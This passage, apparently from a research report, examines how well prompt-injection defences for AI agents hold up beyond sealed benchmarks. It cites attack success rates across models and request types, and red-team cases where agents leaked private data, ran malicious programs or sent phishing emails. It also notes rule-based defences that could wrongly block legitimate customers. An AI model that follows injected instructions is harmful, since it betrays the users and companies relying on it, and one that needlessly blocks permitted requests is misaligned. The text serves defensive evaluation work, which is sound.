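A sealed set can also overstate usefulness, because it contains only the tasks that its authors thought of. For example, the finance defence stops an agent from selling assets and paying the money to an outsider. Li and colleagues point out that their tasks include no customer who legitimately sells shares to pay a bill, so the defence could block every such customer without lowering its measured utility. If these customers made one request in 20, real utility could be as much as 5 points lower than measured.

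The telecom defence that refuses further tickets after the first eight might also interfere with legitimate requests. A business with 20 broken lines after a storm, for example, might need more than eight tickets. Before installing either rule, the company could run it on past customer requests and count how often it would have interfered.

Customers may also give vaguer instructions than the test tasks do. *AutoDojo* sorts user requests by how much they leave to outside content. A request may specify everything, leave out a detail such as the amount of a bill, or leave the action itself open, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. Against ProtectAI with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attacker succeeded on 3.9% of fully specified requests, 6.3% of those missing a detail and 20.8% of open ones. If half of all requests specify everything, 40% leave out a detail and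 10% leave the action open, the overall ASR is about 6.5%. Swapping the shares of fully specified and open requests raises it to about 13% (calculated), although neither the attacker nor the defence has changed.

Replacing the agent's model can matter more than any of this. The benchmark Schneier describes tested three versions of the same release. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A company that moved from Sol to Luna could more than double its risk.

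Automated search fits a defence to one model's weaknesses. The defence for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the file system relies on reminders and on checks by a second copy of that model. If the company switched to a weaker model, the agent and its checker would both get worse. Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each model, so they have no results for a defence whose model has changed.

Old attacks may miss weaknesses in a new model. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, reran 2,679 successful attacks against 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. If the attack success rate on old attacks falls after an upgrade, part of the fall may be because nobody has written attacks for the new model yet.

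A defence that recognises tools by name can fail when it meets new ones. Li and colleagues had to classify Agent-SafetyBench's 66 tools by structure to run published defences on it, because a list of names from their other benchmark would have missed nearly all of them. The defence they found by automated search still worked with the unfamiliar tools in AgentDyn. New tools can also make new kinds of harm possible. CAISI added tasks that involved running malicious programs, stealing whole databases and sending personalised phishing emails, and often got the agent to carry them out.

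Some researchers propose continuing to revise the defence while it is in use. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) argues that ordinary defences don't learn from the attacks they face, and reports that two fixed defences against harmful requests both failed once the attackers adapted. *HASTE* (2026) searches for better harnesses using only a few examples of each new attack. Frequent revision may well be necessary, but the held-out score applies only to the version that was tested, so each important revision needs a new test.

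### Test scores and field results

We found no published comparison of a defence's test score with its measured rate of successful attacks in real use. This applies both to defences found by automated search and to the large developers' own models, although many security figures were published for those models in 2026.

Those figures are hard to compare with each other. VentureBeat, a technology news site, contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with an ASR of 31.5% that Anthropic reported for a browser agent before its safeguards engaged. OpenAI's score covers known attacks of one type, while Anthropic's figure covers 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted as it went. VentureBeat also reports that Google and Meta left such a figure out of their system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

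Two tests of the same models can disagree about which is safest. In the results Schneier gives, Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the reverse order in OpenAI's own average rates for indirect attacks, from an August 2026 update: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The tests differ in their attacks and in how many attempts they allow, and OpenAI may have changed something between them. Whatever the reason, a company can't treat one of these percentages as a forecast. TechRepublic also notes that the rates describe test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

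Trials on real products provide a different kind of evidence. According to VentureBeat, the security firm PromptArmor got Anthropic's Cowork assistant to leak private data with two Claude models. This proves that an attack was possible, but not how often attacks succeed. OpenAI also set GPT-Red against an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent was a real system, but OpenAI still chose the attacker.

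A public challenge to break into a live assistant produced the opposite result, with 6,000 failed attempts. These weren't a random sample of all future attacks, because people who accept a public challenge may be less skilled or less patient than criminals who expect to make money. If they had been, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05% (calculated). Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", takes the result as a sign that attacks have become much harder. He still advises against using such an agent where an attack could do irreversible damage.

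A field rate is difficult to measure because the company doesn't know how many attacks it received or how many it failed to notice. Incident reports include only the successful attacks that someone discovered. A fall in reported incidents could mean that the defence had improved, that attackers had lost interest, or that attacks had become harder to spot.

The company could get part of the answer by planting its own attacks in the live system. Its staff could add harmless instructions to tickets on test accounts, such as a request to text a code word to a number the company owns, and count how often the agent follows them. Because they would know the number of attacks as well as the number of successes, they could compare the success rate with the sealed ASR. The test would show whether the sealed result still holds with the company's current model, tools and customer records, but not how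 well a determined attacker would do.
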